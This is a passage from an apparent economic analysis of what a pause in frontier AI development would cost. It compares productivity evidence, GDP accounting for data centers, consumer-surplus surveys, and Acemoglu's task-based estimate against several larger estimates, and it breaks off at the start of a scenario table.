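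Some economists do see an effect of AI in the national data. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, first wrote that the gains measured in experiments had not yet reached the national statistics, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, who concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth" because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell.

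The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) gives newer figures for a similar group of industries (publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing). Output per worker there grew by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. Productivity in the sector has long grown faster than in the rest of the economy, averaging 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so the latest growth is about 6 percentage points above the sector's average.

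The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but it produces more per worker than most. If it accounts for about 5 percent of GDP, the unusual growth added about 0.3 percentage points to national productivity growth (0.05 × 6). That would be a substantial effect for so small a sector, but AI may not have caused all of it. The sector includes data centers, which need few staff but a lot of expensive equipment. When companies rent more computing power, data centers' labor productivity, or output per worker, rises even if AI has made nobody's work faster. Total factor productivity would subtract the contribution of the new equipment.

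The official accounts cannot show whether AI has raised productivity because they have no separate line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* tries to infer the effect from industry data collected by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates US GDP. In its main model, AI is associated with higher productivity, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. The president of the St. Louis Fed, who describes himself as an optimist about AI, said in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that evidence of a lasting rise in productivity growth is still inconclusive.

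### Why the gains may appear late

Philip Jefferson, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that companies' investment in AI data centers is raising demand and prices now, while higher productivity from AI could hold prices down only later, though he gave no date (Schneider, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, 2026). In another speech, he said that both the timing and the size of the productivity gains remain uncertain (EconoTimes, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, 2026).

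Older technologies took a long time to raise productivity. In the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026), the bank's president, Mary Daly, said that nearly 100 years passed between Michael Faraday generating an electric current and electricity raising productivity growth. In February, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr attributed such delays partly to firms having to retrain workers, find out which practices work and pay for experiments that may fail. Factories gained fully from electricity only after their owners had redesigned them, which took decades, according to *What will AI mean for the labour market?*, a reprint of his remarks in World Commerce Review.

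Economists call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity can dip before it rises. For example, a firm with 100 employees who each produce one unit a day might adapt to AI by taking ten of them off normal work for a year to redesign procedures and train the others. Statisticians count the hours of those ten people but do not count the new procedures as output, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. If the redesign then makes all 100 employees 15 percent more productive, output rises from 90 units a day to 115, and measured productivity rises by 28 percent, almost twice the true gain.

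The uncounted procedures are intangible capital, which RAND, a research organization, lists as one of three measurement problems for new technologies. The other two are quality improvements and the output of services. A bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions more accurately may be providing a better service, but statisticians have no simple way to record the improvement.

The J-curve makes the weak national evidence less surprising, but it is not evidence that a large gain is coming. A technology that never became useful would also begin with heavy spending and no measured benefit. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said in Fortune that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", echoing what the economist Robert Solow had said about computers. Computers later did raise productivity, but that is partly why people remember the comparison.

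Carollo and colleagues still expect AI to have large and lasting effects because, like electricity and similar technologies, it spreads widely, leads to related inventions, and has a core technology that keeps improving. A frontier pause would suspend only the improvement of the best models, so some of the delayed gains would still arrive during the pause.

### How data centers enter GDP

National accountants calculate GDP by adding up spending:

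GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

The full cost of building a data center counts as investment, but GDP measures only domestic production, so statisticians subtract imports. Suppose a data center costs $1 billion, of which $700 million is for computers, $100 million for communications equipment and $200 million for construction. If 90 percent of the computers, 80 percent of the communications equipment and 10 percent of the construction inputs are imported, imports total $730 million. The project then adds $1 billion to investment but only $270 million to GDP.

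Those import shares come from Furman (2026), *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate how different the economy would be without the boom. He compared spending on data centers and their equipment, which now runs at about $840 billion a year, with its trend from 2015 to 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumed that 75 percent of the additional spending went on imports and that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in response to higher demand. He then added the effect of the stock market boom, which makes households feel richer and spend more.

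| Case in Furman's simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers alone, to the third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data centers and the stock boom, to the third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data centers alone, spending steady at 1.6% of GDP, to the end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data centers alone, spending rising by 0.5% of GDP a year, to the end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

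The import share greatly affects how much of the additional spending reaches American producers. If 75 percent goes abroad, spending of 1.3 percent of GDP leaves them about 0.3 percent. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ, Carollo and colleagues put the share closer to half, which would leave about 0.65 percent. Furman thinks the true share could be higher than 75 percent, which would make his estimate too large. He also warns that he used only one model.

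The simulation omits any productivity gain from AI, so it measures how much work the boom creates for builders, suppliers and shops. An estimate of the forgone benefit should instead count what people would eventually gain from better models, minus the cost of developing and running them.

### Spending as a cost

Building a data center uses workers, electricity and materials that could have gone to something else. If two companies build identical models and one spends twice as much, its spending adds more to GDP that year, but its customers are no better off. If a third company builds the same model at a tenth of the cost, GDP may be lower at first even though the country has gained. The spending makes the country better off only if people value the resulting services at more than they cost.

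GDP also counts investment before subtracting wear and tear. If a company buys $1 billion of chips that last five years, it must spend about $200 million a year just to maintain the same computing capacity, and that spending, minus any imports, adds to GDP. This matters more for AI chips than for railroads or office buildings, which last for decades.

Still, the spending may be evidence about AI's benefits, because companies would not pay so much if they expected little in return. Wachter and Wachter (2026) use this reasoning to infer firms' expectations from their investment. Five firms raised their capital spending from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. In the Wachters' model, spending on this scale makes sense if the firms think a boom might multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7.

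This method measures expectations, which can be wrong. A firm may also invest to take customers from its rivals, in which case its expected return is larger than the benefit to the country. For judging a pause, the estimate has an advantage over statistics on past productivity because investors are paying for future gains, which presumably include gains from models that do not exist yet. But it covers the whole future of AI, so it cannot separate the value of better models from the value of selling existing ones to more people.

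### What the workers and materials would do instead

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026) responded to a reader who feared that an AI slowdown would burst a bubble and wreck the economy. He criticized people who subtract data centers' contribution from recent growth and treat the result as what growth would have been without them. That calculation assumes that the electricians, land and money now going into data centers would otherwise be idle.

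There is some evidence that the boom is taking resources from other uses. In the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) writes that data center investment is pushing interest rates up, but that lower housing investment is offsetting the pressure for now. Furman calculates that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Nonresidential construction outside data centers and power fell 13 percent in a year.

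Factors unrelated to AI could explain part of these declines, including the largest, a 22 percent fall in factory construction. Higher prices are more direct evidence of competition for the same supplies. The New York Fed (2026) reports that AI demand has raised the cost of inputs such as memory chips, and that consumer electronics now cost more as a result. If data center investment fell, some of these products would become cheaper.

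The resources would take time to move, though. An electrician could switch to building apartments within weeks, but a factory designed to make AI chips has few other uses. Yglesias's argument is strongest when the economy is near full employment, as Furman says it is now. In a deep recession, many of the people who lost work on data centers might not find other jobs for years.

### A temporary slump and a lasting loss

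Economists who have studied an end to the boom mostly expect a mild slowdown. Using the Federal Reserve's model, Furman finds that if the data center boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter point lower the year after. A slowdown of that size would not cause a recession in an economy growing at 2 percent or more.

Capital Economics reached a similar conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), the firm's chief economist, Neil Shearing, put the loss at about 0.3 points of growth. His colleague Brown argued that a recession is unlikely if demand for AI services holds up, because data centers take a long time to build and companies would have reason to finish those already under way. Technology firms have also hired relatively few people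 during the boom, which limits the jobs at risk. In an undated analysis, Capital Economics was gloomier and expected a burst bubble to cause a shallow recession. The firm said households and businesses would keep cheap access to the technology afterward, but warned that the damage could be worse in five to ten years if the economy came to depend on AI investment.

The fall could be steeper than these estimates suggest. Federal Reserve Chairman Kevin Warsh described a case in which returns on AI disappoint, share prices fall, growth slows and unemployment rises noticeably (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*). A pause could itself cause stock market losses, and economic models based on past data may underestimate how strongly investors would react to an event with no precedent, such as a government ban on more capable AI models.

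A frontier pause would be less disruptive than the end of the boom in some ways, because customers would still pay for existing models and companies would still need data centers to run them. Companies that were building mainly to train larger models would have less reason to continue. The effect on investment would therefore depend on how companies split their computing power between training and serving customers, and on how long they expected the pause to last.

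A slump of any size differs from a lag in technology because governments know how to shorten it. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens recommends the standard response to a recession if AI spending reverses, which is to restore demand through lower interest rates, tax cuts or more public spending. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve was expected to raise rates from a range of 3.75 to 4 percent, so it had considerable room to cut. These tools would not replace the medical research or software that a delayed model would have produced.

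Suppose Furman's slowdown leaves GDP 0.5 percent lower in the first year and 0.75 percent lower in the second, and the gap then closes evenly over the next three years. The total loss is 2 percent of one year's GDP (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25). In the illustration at the start, where better models added half a percent of GDP a year, a two-year pause with a permanent lag cost 9.5 percent over ten years. If better models added only a tenth as much, the lag would cost just under 1 percent, less than the slowdown. For someone who expects little from new models, an abrupt start to a pause is therefore a bigger concern than its length.

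US GDP also excludes losses abroad. Shearing expects a pullback to hurt the economies that supply the equipment more, particularly Taiwan and South Korea. Because the United States imports a large share of that equipment, its suppliers would bear much of the loss.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Productivity statistics leave out most of the value people get from free or cheap AI tools. Economists at Stanford and elsewhere estimate that value through a project called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* describes the method and estimates US consumer surplus from generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

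The calculation has three steps:

1. The economists ask a sample of people whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in exchange for a sum of money, such as $10, $100 or $200.
2. From the answers they estimate the smallest payment the average user would accept. Someone who gives up a paid tool also saves the subscription, so this payment measures the value of the tool beyond its price, which is the consumer surplus.
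3. They multiply the average by the number of users.

If the $183 billion is a yearly total, as its size suggests, it equals about 0.6 percent of a $30 trillion economy. Divided among 130 million users, roughly half of American adults, it would come to about $117 a month each. The typical user values chatbots at less than this, because the average is far above the median and a small number of people with very high valuations account for much of the total. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether those people answered carefully.

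The sample may also be biased in favor of AI. Participants come from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and probably use digital tools more than other Americans do. The economists set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, but these do not correct for interest in technology. People also often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so estimates of this kind are higher than those based on what people would pay.

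Some of the surplus may already be in GDP. A freelance designer who earns $300 more a month with AI might demand at least that much to give it up, but her extra earnings already count as output. Adding the whole $183 billion to GDP would then count part of the benefit twice. A student might want AI mainly because her classmates have it, and would ask for much less to give it up if they had to give it up too.

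These weaknesses affect the level of the estimate more than its growth, as long as the economists ask similar people the same questions each time. The surplus rose by 58 percent in a year. From July 2025 to March 2026, most of the increase came from users valuing the tools more highly. From March to July 2026, it came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

### Whether a pause would remove the surplus

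A frontier pause would leave people with all the tools that the economists asked them to give up. The $183 billion a year is therefore an estimate of the cost of banning chatbots, not of a pause.

A pause could still slow the surplus's growth. Only part of the $67 billion increase over the past year could have depended on newer models, since the number of users also grew. The rise in value per user up to March might reflect better models, but people may also have found more uses for the models they already had. The small fall after March is weak evidence that new models were not making each user much better off, because newcomers may value AI less than early users and pull the average down even if early users gained from better models.

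The surplus from existing tools might rise during a pause if companies used the computing power freed from training to offer higher usage limits or lower prices. It could fall if a treaty restricted chips and made AI services scarcer.

With a small change to the survey, the economists could come much closer to measuring the cost of a pause. They could ask people how much they would need to be paid to use only last year's models for a month. The answers would give the surplus from one year of progress, at least for people who had used both versions long enough to notice the difference. This estimate would still omit products that nobody has used yet, such as a medicine that a later model might help discover.

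## Acemoglu's estimate and others built the same way

National statistics cannot isolate the effect of AI, so many economists estimate it from the bottom up, by working out what AI saves on each kind of task and adding up the savings. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting". The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he calculated that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Other economists have put different numbers into much the same formula and got results up to ten times as large.

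A higher estimate of the gains from AI implies a higher cost for a pause only if the additional gain depends on newer models, and most of it doesn't. Supporters of a pause may overlook this and use the low figure as its cost, and opponents may do the same with one of the higher figures.

### Hulten's theorem

Suppose an economy spends $100 a year producing goods and services, and $5 of that goes on bookkeeping. If new software cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 10 percent, it frees 50 cents' worth of labor and equipment for other work. The economy can then produce about 0.5 percent more with the same resources. Hulten's theorem is the general form of this result: a small efficiency gain in one activity raises TFP by the gain times the activity's share of the economy. When several activities improve, their contributions add up:

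TFP gain = (share of activity 1 × saving in activity 1) + (share of activity 2 × saving in activity 2) + …

The theorem holds only if markets are competitive, so that a bookkeeper's wage matches what she could produce in another job. The people and equipment that the software frees must also find other uses. Finally, the gain must be small, because a large gain changes how much people spend on the activity, and multiplying by the original share then gives the wrong result.

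When gains are large, it is also easy to multiply by the wrong number, as Merali did by treating a rise in output per hour as a cost saving.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

Acemoglu applies the theorem to all the tasks that AI might affect. His formula has four inputs, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from his own research center, lists as follows:

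1. Tasks exposed to AI make up 20 percent of GDP. This comes from a study that rated how much of each task language models could do.
2. AI will be worth using for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years.
3. Where firms use AI, it cuts labor costs by 27 percent. This is the average of the 14 percent gain in the early draft of the customer support study and the 40 percent saving in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment.
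4. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of the exposed tasks. AI saves nothing on the rest, such as offices and equipment.

Multiplying them gives the headline figure:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

In an article for Fortune (2024), Acemoglu explained the result with two numbers. AI would meaningfully affect 4.6 percent of tasks (0.20 × 0.23), and businesses would gain about 14 percent on those tasks (0.27 × 0.535). This 14 percent matches the customer support result only by coincidence.

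The 27 percent average combines a rise in output per hour for support agents with a cut in time for writing. Support agents who handle 14 percent more issues an hour need 12 percent less time for each one. Using 12 instead of 14 changes the estimate only slightly, lowering the average saving to 26 percent and the final result to 0.64 percent.

Acemoglu then argues that even 0.66 percent could be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where it is clear what a good result looks like. Many other tasks are hard to learn because the right decision depends on the situation and nobody can measure objectively who does them well. Deciding whether to settle a lawsuit is one example. Allowing for smaller savings on such tasks lowers his estimate to less than 0.53 percent. A reduction of this size would follow if, for instance, 27 percent of the affected tasks were hard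 to learn and AI saved only a quarter as much on them:

0.66 × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) ≈ 0.53

GDP rises by more than TFP because firms respond to higher productivity by investing more. If capital eventually grows as fast as output, the gain in GDP equals the gain in TFP divided by labor's share of income. With a labor share of 60 percent, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent becomes a GDP gain of 1.1 percent. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's range for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, and the upper end requires even more investment. The TFP figure is the better starting point for estimating what a pause would cost because it leaves out the gain from additional equipment.

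### Changing one input at a time

The table shows how much Acemoglu's result changes when one input changes and the other three stay the same. The alternative values come from other economists' estimates, except for the two extreme savings and adoption rates.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Exposed tasks make up 40% of GDP, not 20% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
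| Exposed tasks make up 60% of GDP | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| AI is worth using for 50% of exposed tasks, not 23% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| AI is worth using for all exposed tasks | 2.9% | 0.29 |
| AI cuts labor costs by 40%, not 27% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| AI cuts labor costs by 89% (work gets done nine times as fast) | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| Labor makes up 57% of costs, not 53.5% | 0.71% | 0.07 |

The last row matches the figure in Acemoglu's first draft, which people still quote. None of these changes raises the gain to 0.3 points a year. Economists who get much larger estimates from this formula raise several inputs at once, and the increases multiply.

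Leaving out the 23 percent raises the result more than fourfold. Merali's projection has no such term, and including the 23 percent would lower its projected gain from 20 percent to 4.6 percent.

### Where the larger estimates come from

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula and get 0.68 points a year, ten times Acemoglu's result:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent over ten years

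The biggest difference is the exposed share. Aghion and Bunel take their 60 percent from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its tasks. That study measured a share of tasks, not of GDP, and they assume the two are similar.

They have a stronger case on the second input. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which found that American firms would profit from using it for 23 percent of suitable tasks at the costs of the time. Keeping this figure fixed for ten years assumes that AI will not get cheaper. If costs fell by 22 percent a year, in line with one estimate for computing, the share would reach about 50 percent within a decade, or about 80 percent if costs fell by 50 percent a year.

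The cost of using language models has fallen much faster than either rate. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 13 a year. But firms that adopt a model also pay for other things, such as training staff, and those costs may not fall as quickly.

To estimate labor savings, Aghion and Bunel add the GitHub Copilot experiment, in which freelancers wrote a web server 56 percent faster. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrow. For the support assistant, they use 25 percent, the gain after a few months of use, instead of 14 percent. Their average labor saving is 40 percent. Acemoglu was right to be wary of the Copilot experiment, because later studies found that little of programmers' additional code reached users.

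Aghion and Bunel get anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year from the formula, depending on which values they choose from the literature. They also made estimates without these inputs, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 points a year to labor productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched that of computers and the internet in the United States around 2000. Electricity and computers are among the most successful technologies in history, so using them as the comparison means assuming much of what the estimates are supposed to show.

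An estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is much closer to Acemoglu's. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimates that AI will raise TFP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about 0.15 percentage points a year. Arnon keeps Acemoglu's 23 percent but doubles the exposed share to 40 percent.

The doubling comes from a disagreement over how to read one dataset. Its creators sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and gave each group a score. Tasks where AI could do 50 to 90 percent of the work scored 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took this to mean that AI could do exactly half the work, and left these tasks out because he counted only those above half. Arnon counts them at 70 percent. Arnon's reading is better on this point because it follows the original definitions.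 Using the dataset's own scores as weights gives almost the same total, 38 percent.

Arnon adds a timeline for adoption, modeled on how earlier technologies spread. AI's contribution grows from 0.01 points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 in 2032. It then shrinks as firms run out of profitable places to introduce AI, and the total gain reaches 3.7 percent by 2075. The cost of a delay depends on when the gains would have arrived, which an average for the decade doesn't show.

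Economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, replace the 23 percent with forecasts of how many firms will adopt AI. They also model how savings in one industry lower costs in others that buy from it. Their first paper, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP a year. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.3 to 0.7 for the United States and gains up to 50 percent smaller in the other G7 economies, such as Germany and Japan. A newer version of *Miracle or Myth?* gives 0.3 to 0.9, according to its abstract, which is reprinted in the Japanese blog post *奇跡か伝説か?* (himaginary, 2025).

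The highest of these estimates is from Goldman Sachs, whose economists estimate in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* that AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over ten years if adoption is widespread. They assume that AI will eventually automate 25 percent of work tasks, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent. Replacing his figure with theirs and keeping his other inputs would give a TFP gain of about 0.36 points a year (0.25 × 0.27 × 0.535 ÷ 10). The rest of the difference comes partly from their assumptions that workers whose tasks are automated will move to other productive work and that firms will invest enough to equip them.

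Goldman's figure is for labor productivity, not TFP. In the first OECD version, the gain in labor productivity was about one and a half times the gain in TFP. By that ratio, Goldman's 1.5 points correspond to roughly 1 point of TFP.

| Estimate | TFP gain, in points a year | Input that differs most from Acemoglu's |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, with hard-to-learn tasks | 0.05 | |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | |
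| Arnon, average to 2035 | 0.15 | Exposed share of 40% instead of 20% |
| OECD economists, newer version | 0.3 to 0.9 | Forecast adoption instead of the 23% |
| Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | 0.68 | Exposed share of 60% instead of 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | About 1.0 (converted) | 25% of tasks automated instead of 4.6% |

Goldman expected AI to add only 0.4 points to US GDP growth by 2034, because adoption takes time, though people often quote the bank's 1.5 points as a forecast for the coming decade. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on Goldman's comparison of AI with the personal computer, whose contribution to productivity growth peaked at 0.6 points 12 years after its debut. If AI follows the same path from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the gains will arrive around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034.

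In October, the bank updated its forecast of job losses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported that the economist Joseph Briggs expects companies to delay many of the layoffs until a recession. Job losses, like the fall in young Americans' employment, do not measure output.

### Objections and Acemoglu's replies

Most critics of Acemoglu's estimate object that his inputs describe old technology. The support assistant ran on GPT-3 and the writing experiment used GPT-3.5. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, compares his inputs with those in a January 2026 report by Anthropic. In the experiments behind his estimate, people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI. Anthropic reported speedups of 9 to 12 times, based on conversations with Claude in late 2025. The company first estimated a gain of 1.8 percentage points in annual productivity growth,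 then lowered it to between 0.7 and 1.2.

Anthropic's figures probably overstate the typical saving, because Anthropic sells the model and people tend to bring it the tasks it handles well. The higher estimate comes mainly from leaving out the 23 percent, not from the higher speed. If work gets done nine times as fast, AI saves 89 percent of the time, and Acemoglu's formula gives 0.22 points a year with the 23 percent and 0.95 points without it. Anthropic left it out on the grounds that people would not use Claude if it were not worth the cost.

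Acemoglu replies that most research still overstates AI's benefits because it tests easy, well-defined tasks. In June 2026 he repeated his forecast almost unchanged in an interview with Fortune. He expects a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated and GDP 1 to 1.5 percent higher (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He argued that automation pays only if machines are much cheaper or better than people, and that the cost of fitting AI into a firm can cancel a modest gain.

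Acemoglu has a point about the tasks, since OpenAI's GDPval test gave models complete instructions and they did worse with less context. But his 2024 draft had already allowed for hard-to-learn tasks when it put the gain at less than 0.55 percent, and 2026 models can do far more than those behind his inputs. The 27 percent figure is out of date, at least for programming and writing. Leaving the forecast unchanged is reasonable only if obstacles outside his economic model, such as the cost of reorganizing a firm, are so large that better AI makes little difference.

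Other objections concern what the formula leaves out. Acemoglu distinguishes four ways AI could raise productivity: automating more tasks, helping people with tasks they still do, improving machines that already do automated work, and creating new tasks or products. His calculation covers only the first two. It also omits faster research, as do Arnon's and Aghion and Bunel's calculations. Aghion and Bunel say their result may be a lower bound for this reason.

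Faster research could matter more than everything in the formula. Suppose research contributes 1 percentage point of yearly growth, and AI makes researchers 10 percent more productive. Growth then rises by about 0.1 points a year, which is more than Acemoglu's whole estimate. This boost lasts as long as the research does, while automating a fixed set of tasks stops adding to growth once every firm has adopted AI. But Aghion and Bunel point out that although an AI system can propose millions of new materials, people must still test them in a laboratory, so nobody knows how soon the benefits would arrive.

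Haskel uses a different method, which captures some of what task accounting misses. It treats AI as an innovation and estimates its effect from how much firms invest in software, research and other intangible assets. According to MS2Discovery, which hosted a talk on this work, the estimate is as much as 1 percentage point a year of labor productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. It assumes that investment in AI will pay off much as past investment in software did.

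Acemoglu agrees that new tasks are important, and told Fortune that they are the real way for AI to complement people. But he said in MIT's article, "I don't think we know those yet." He also warns that some new tasks could do harm. Designing algorithms to manipulate people online, for example, adds to GDP while making others worse off, and society would lose nothing if a pause delayed such work.

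Leaving out an effect because nobody can measure it amounts to assuming it is zero, though, and zero is probably too low for research. In a 2024 Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen similarly objects that Acemoglu's total is too low. Cowen considers a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year plausible, whereas Acemoglu's first draft predicted about 0.7 percent for the whole decade.

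The condition that gains must be small matters less. The MIT calculator includes three scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues, who calculated the gain both by simple multiplication and with a full model. In the mildest scenario, both methods give about 0.7 percent over six years. In the most extreme one, AI affects half of all tasks and people use it in 60 percent of cases. Multiplication then gives 14.4 percent and the full model 13.4 percent. If Acemoglu's estimate is too low, the likely reasons are his inputs and omissions, not the theorem. However, the theorem can't be relied on for scenarios in which AI does nearly all work.

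The condition about competition could change the estimate in either direction. Aghion and Bunel worry that the few large companies that dominate computing power and data will keep out new firms, which would reduce the gains. But if AI helps smaller companies challenge dominant ones, the economy could gain more than the formula predicts.

### What the estimate describes under a pause

Three of Acemoglu's inputs reflect the AI of about 2023: what language models could do, what computer vision cost, and how much time early chatbots saved. He holds all three constant over the decade. Whatever he intended, the result is therefore the gain from spreading 2023 technology to every task where it was worth using. A frontier pause would allow that spread to continue, so the 0.66 percent is closer to what an economy would gain during a pause than to what it would lose.

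The Penn Wharton estimate can be read in a similar way. Kent Smetters, who directs the group, said in the Concord Coalition's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that its 1.5 percent was "for the type of AI that is very prevalent right now". That isn't quite accurate, because Arnon assumes that labor savings will rise from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades as AI improves. If they rise evenly over 30 years, they will reach 30 percent by 2035. Holding them at 25 percent would then remove a sixth of the gain that Arnon projects for that year. Better models contribute at most that sixth through larger savings, because some of the increase could come from more practice with existing models.

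Even Aghion and Bunel's much larger estimate requires few advances in AI. They get a higher exposed share by measuring exposure differently, a higher profitable share from cheaper computing, and larger savings from experiments with tools that existed in 2022 and 2023. If they are right and Acemoglu is wrong, existing AI is worth about ten times as much as he thinks, and most of that benefit would survive a pause. Replacing 0.07 points with 0.68 therefore strengthens the case for adopting AI but adds little to the case against a pause. This argument is weakest on the 60 percent exposed share, because some of the work it includes may be beyond existing models.

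Acemoglu's figure is still a poor forecast of an economy under a pause. A pause that began in 2027 would leave people with the models of 2027, which are much better and cheaper than those he used. Suppose they cut the time on a task by 45 percent, as Merali's experiment found on average, and are worth using for half of the exposed tasks. The same formula then gives 2.4 percent over ten years:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.45 × 0.535 = 0.024

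Acemoglu would also deny that he was describing a world without AI progress. He presented 4.6 percent as the share of tasks that AI could meaningfully affect within a decade, and he stood by a similar number after three years of better models. If his forecast already includes future progress, newer models could add at most the entire gain he predicts, and each year of delay would cost at most about 0.07 percent of output. Using the forecast this way means taking on trust his judgment that progress will matter little, because nothing in the calculation supports it.

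Acemoglu's own remarks suggest that larger gains depend heavily on newer models. In his 2024 article, he wrote that doctors could use AI for diagnosis only if it became much more reliable. In June 2026 he said that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can). He doubts that AGI is close. *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported in April that he does not expect widespread automation in the next few years. But in October he called AI "potentially very important and transformative", in a debate that the economist Joshua Gans collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026).

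Many supporters of a pause who cite his estimate as its cost reject the assumption behind it. His estimate is small because he expects no AI systems within the decade that can do most human work, while they want a pause because they think AI companies may soon build such systems. If he is right, a pause would give up little but would also prevent less of what they fear. If AI is advancing as fast as they think, his figure is far too low for the gains that a pause would delay.

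The formula could still help estimate the cost of a pause if economists ran it twice, once with the models available when the pause began and once with the models that would otherwise have followed. Suppose ten years of progress raised the share of work exposed to AI from 20 to 30 percent and the labor saving from 45 to 60 percent, and AI was worth using for half of the exposed tasks in both cases. The gain would be 4.8 percent instead of 2.4, so half of it would depend on newer models. These improvements are hypothetical. For a real estimate, economists would need to measure how much each new generation of models adds to the work AI can do and the time it saves.

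## Growth scenarios and expert forecasts

Acemoglu and the economists who used his formula each estimated a total gain from AI. Other researchers have forecast output under several scenarios, in which AI improves slowly or quickly. Subtracting a slow-progress forecast from a fast-progress one gives a rough value for better models, which a single total cannot provide. The forecasts vary widely, with annual US growth in 2030 ranging from 2.4 to 15.4 percent in one set of scenarios. In a survey, the typical economist expected only 3.5 percent even if AI came to outperform people at most kinds of work.

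### How the Anthropic Institute's model works

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the Anthropic Institute, has the widest range of scenarios. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the company's economics team built the model, so a company that sells AI paid for the work. Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

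The model covers the United States up to the start of 2030. It turns automation into output in five steps:

1. AI can affect a certain share of all the tasks in the economy. The economists count only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers.
2. People use AI for only some of the occasions on which such a task comes up. A law firm might review 40 of every 100 contracts with AI and the rest without it.
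3. Each use lowers the cost of the task. Multiplying these three numbers by labor's 60 percent share of income gives the approximate gain in TFP, as in Acemoglu's method.
4. Where AI replaces a worker instead of helping one, computers and other capital take over the task. Firms buy more of this capital, which raises GDP further.
5. Some displaced workers have to find jobs outside cognitive work. Because searching takes time and cognitive wages fall only gradually, unemployment rises.

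Korinek and colleagues set the inputs for three scenarios. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14 percent of tasks and people used it about 10 percent of the times those tasks came up.

| Input at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
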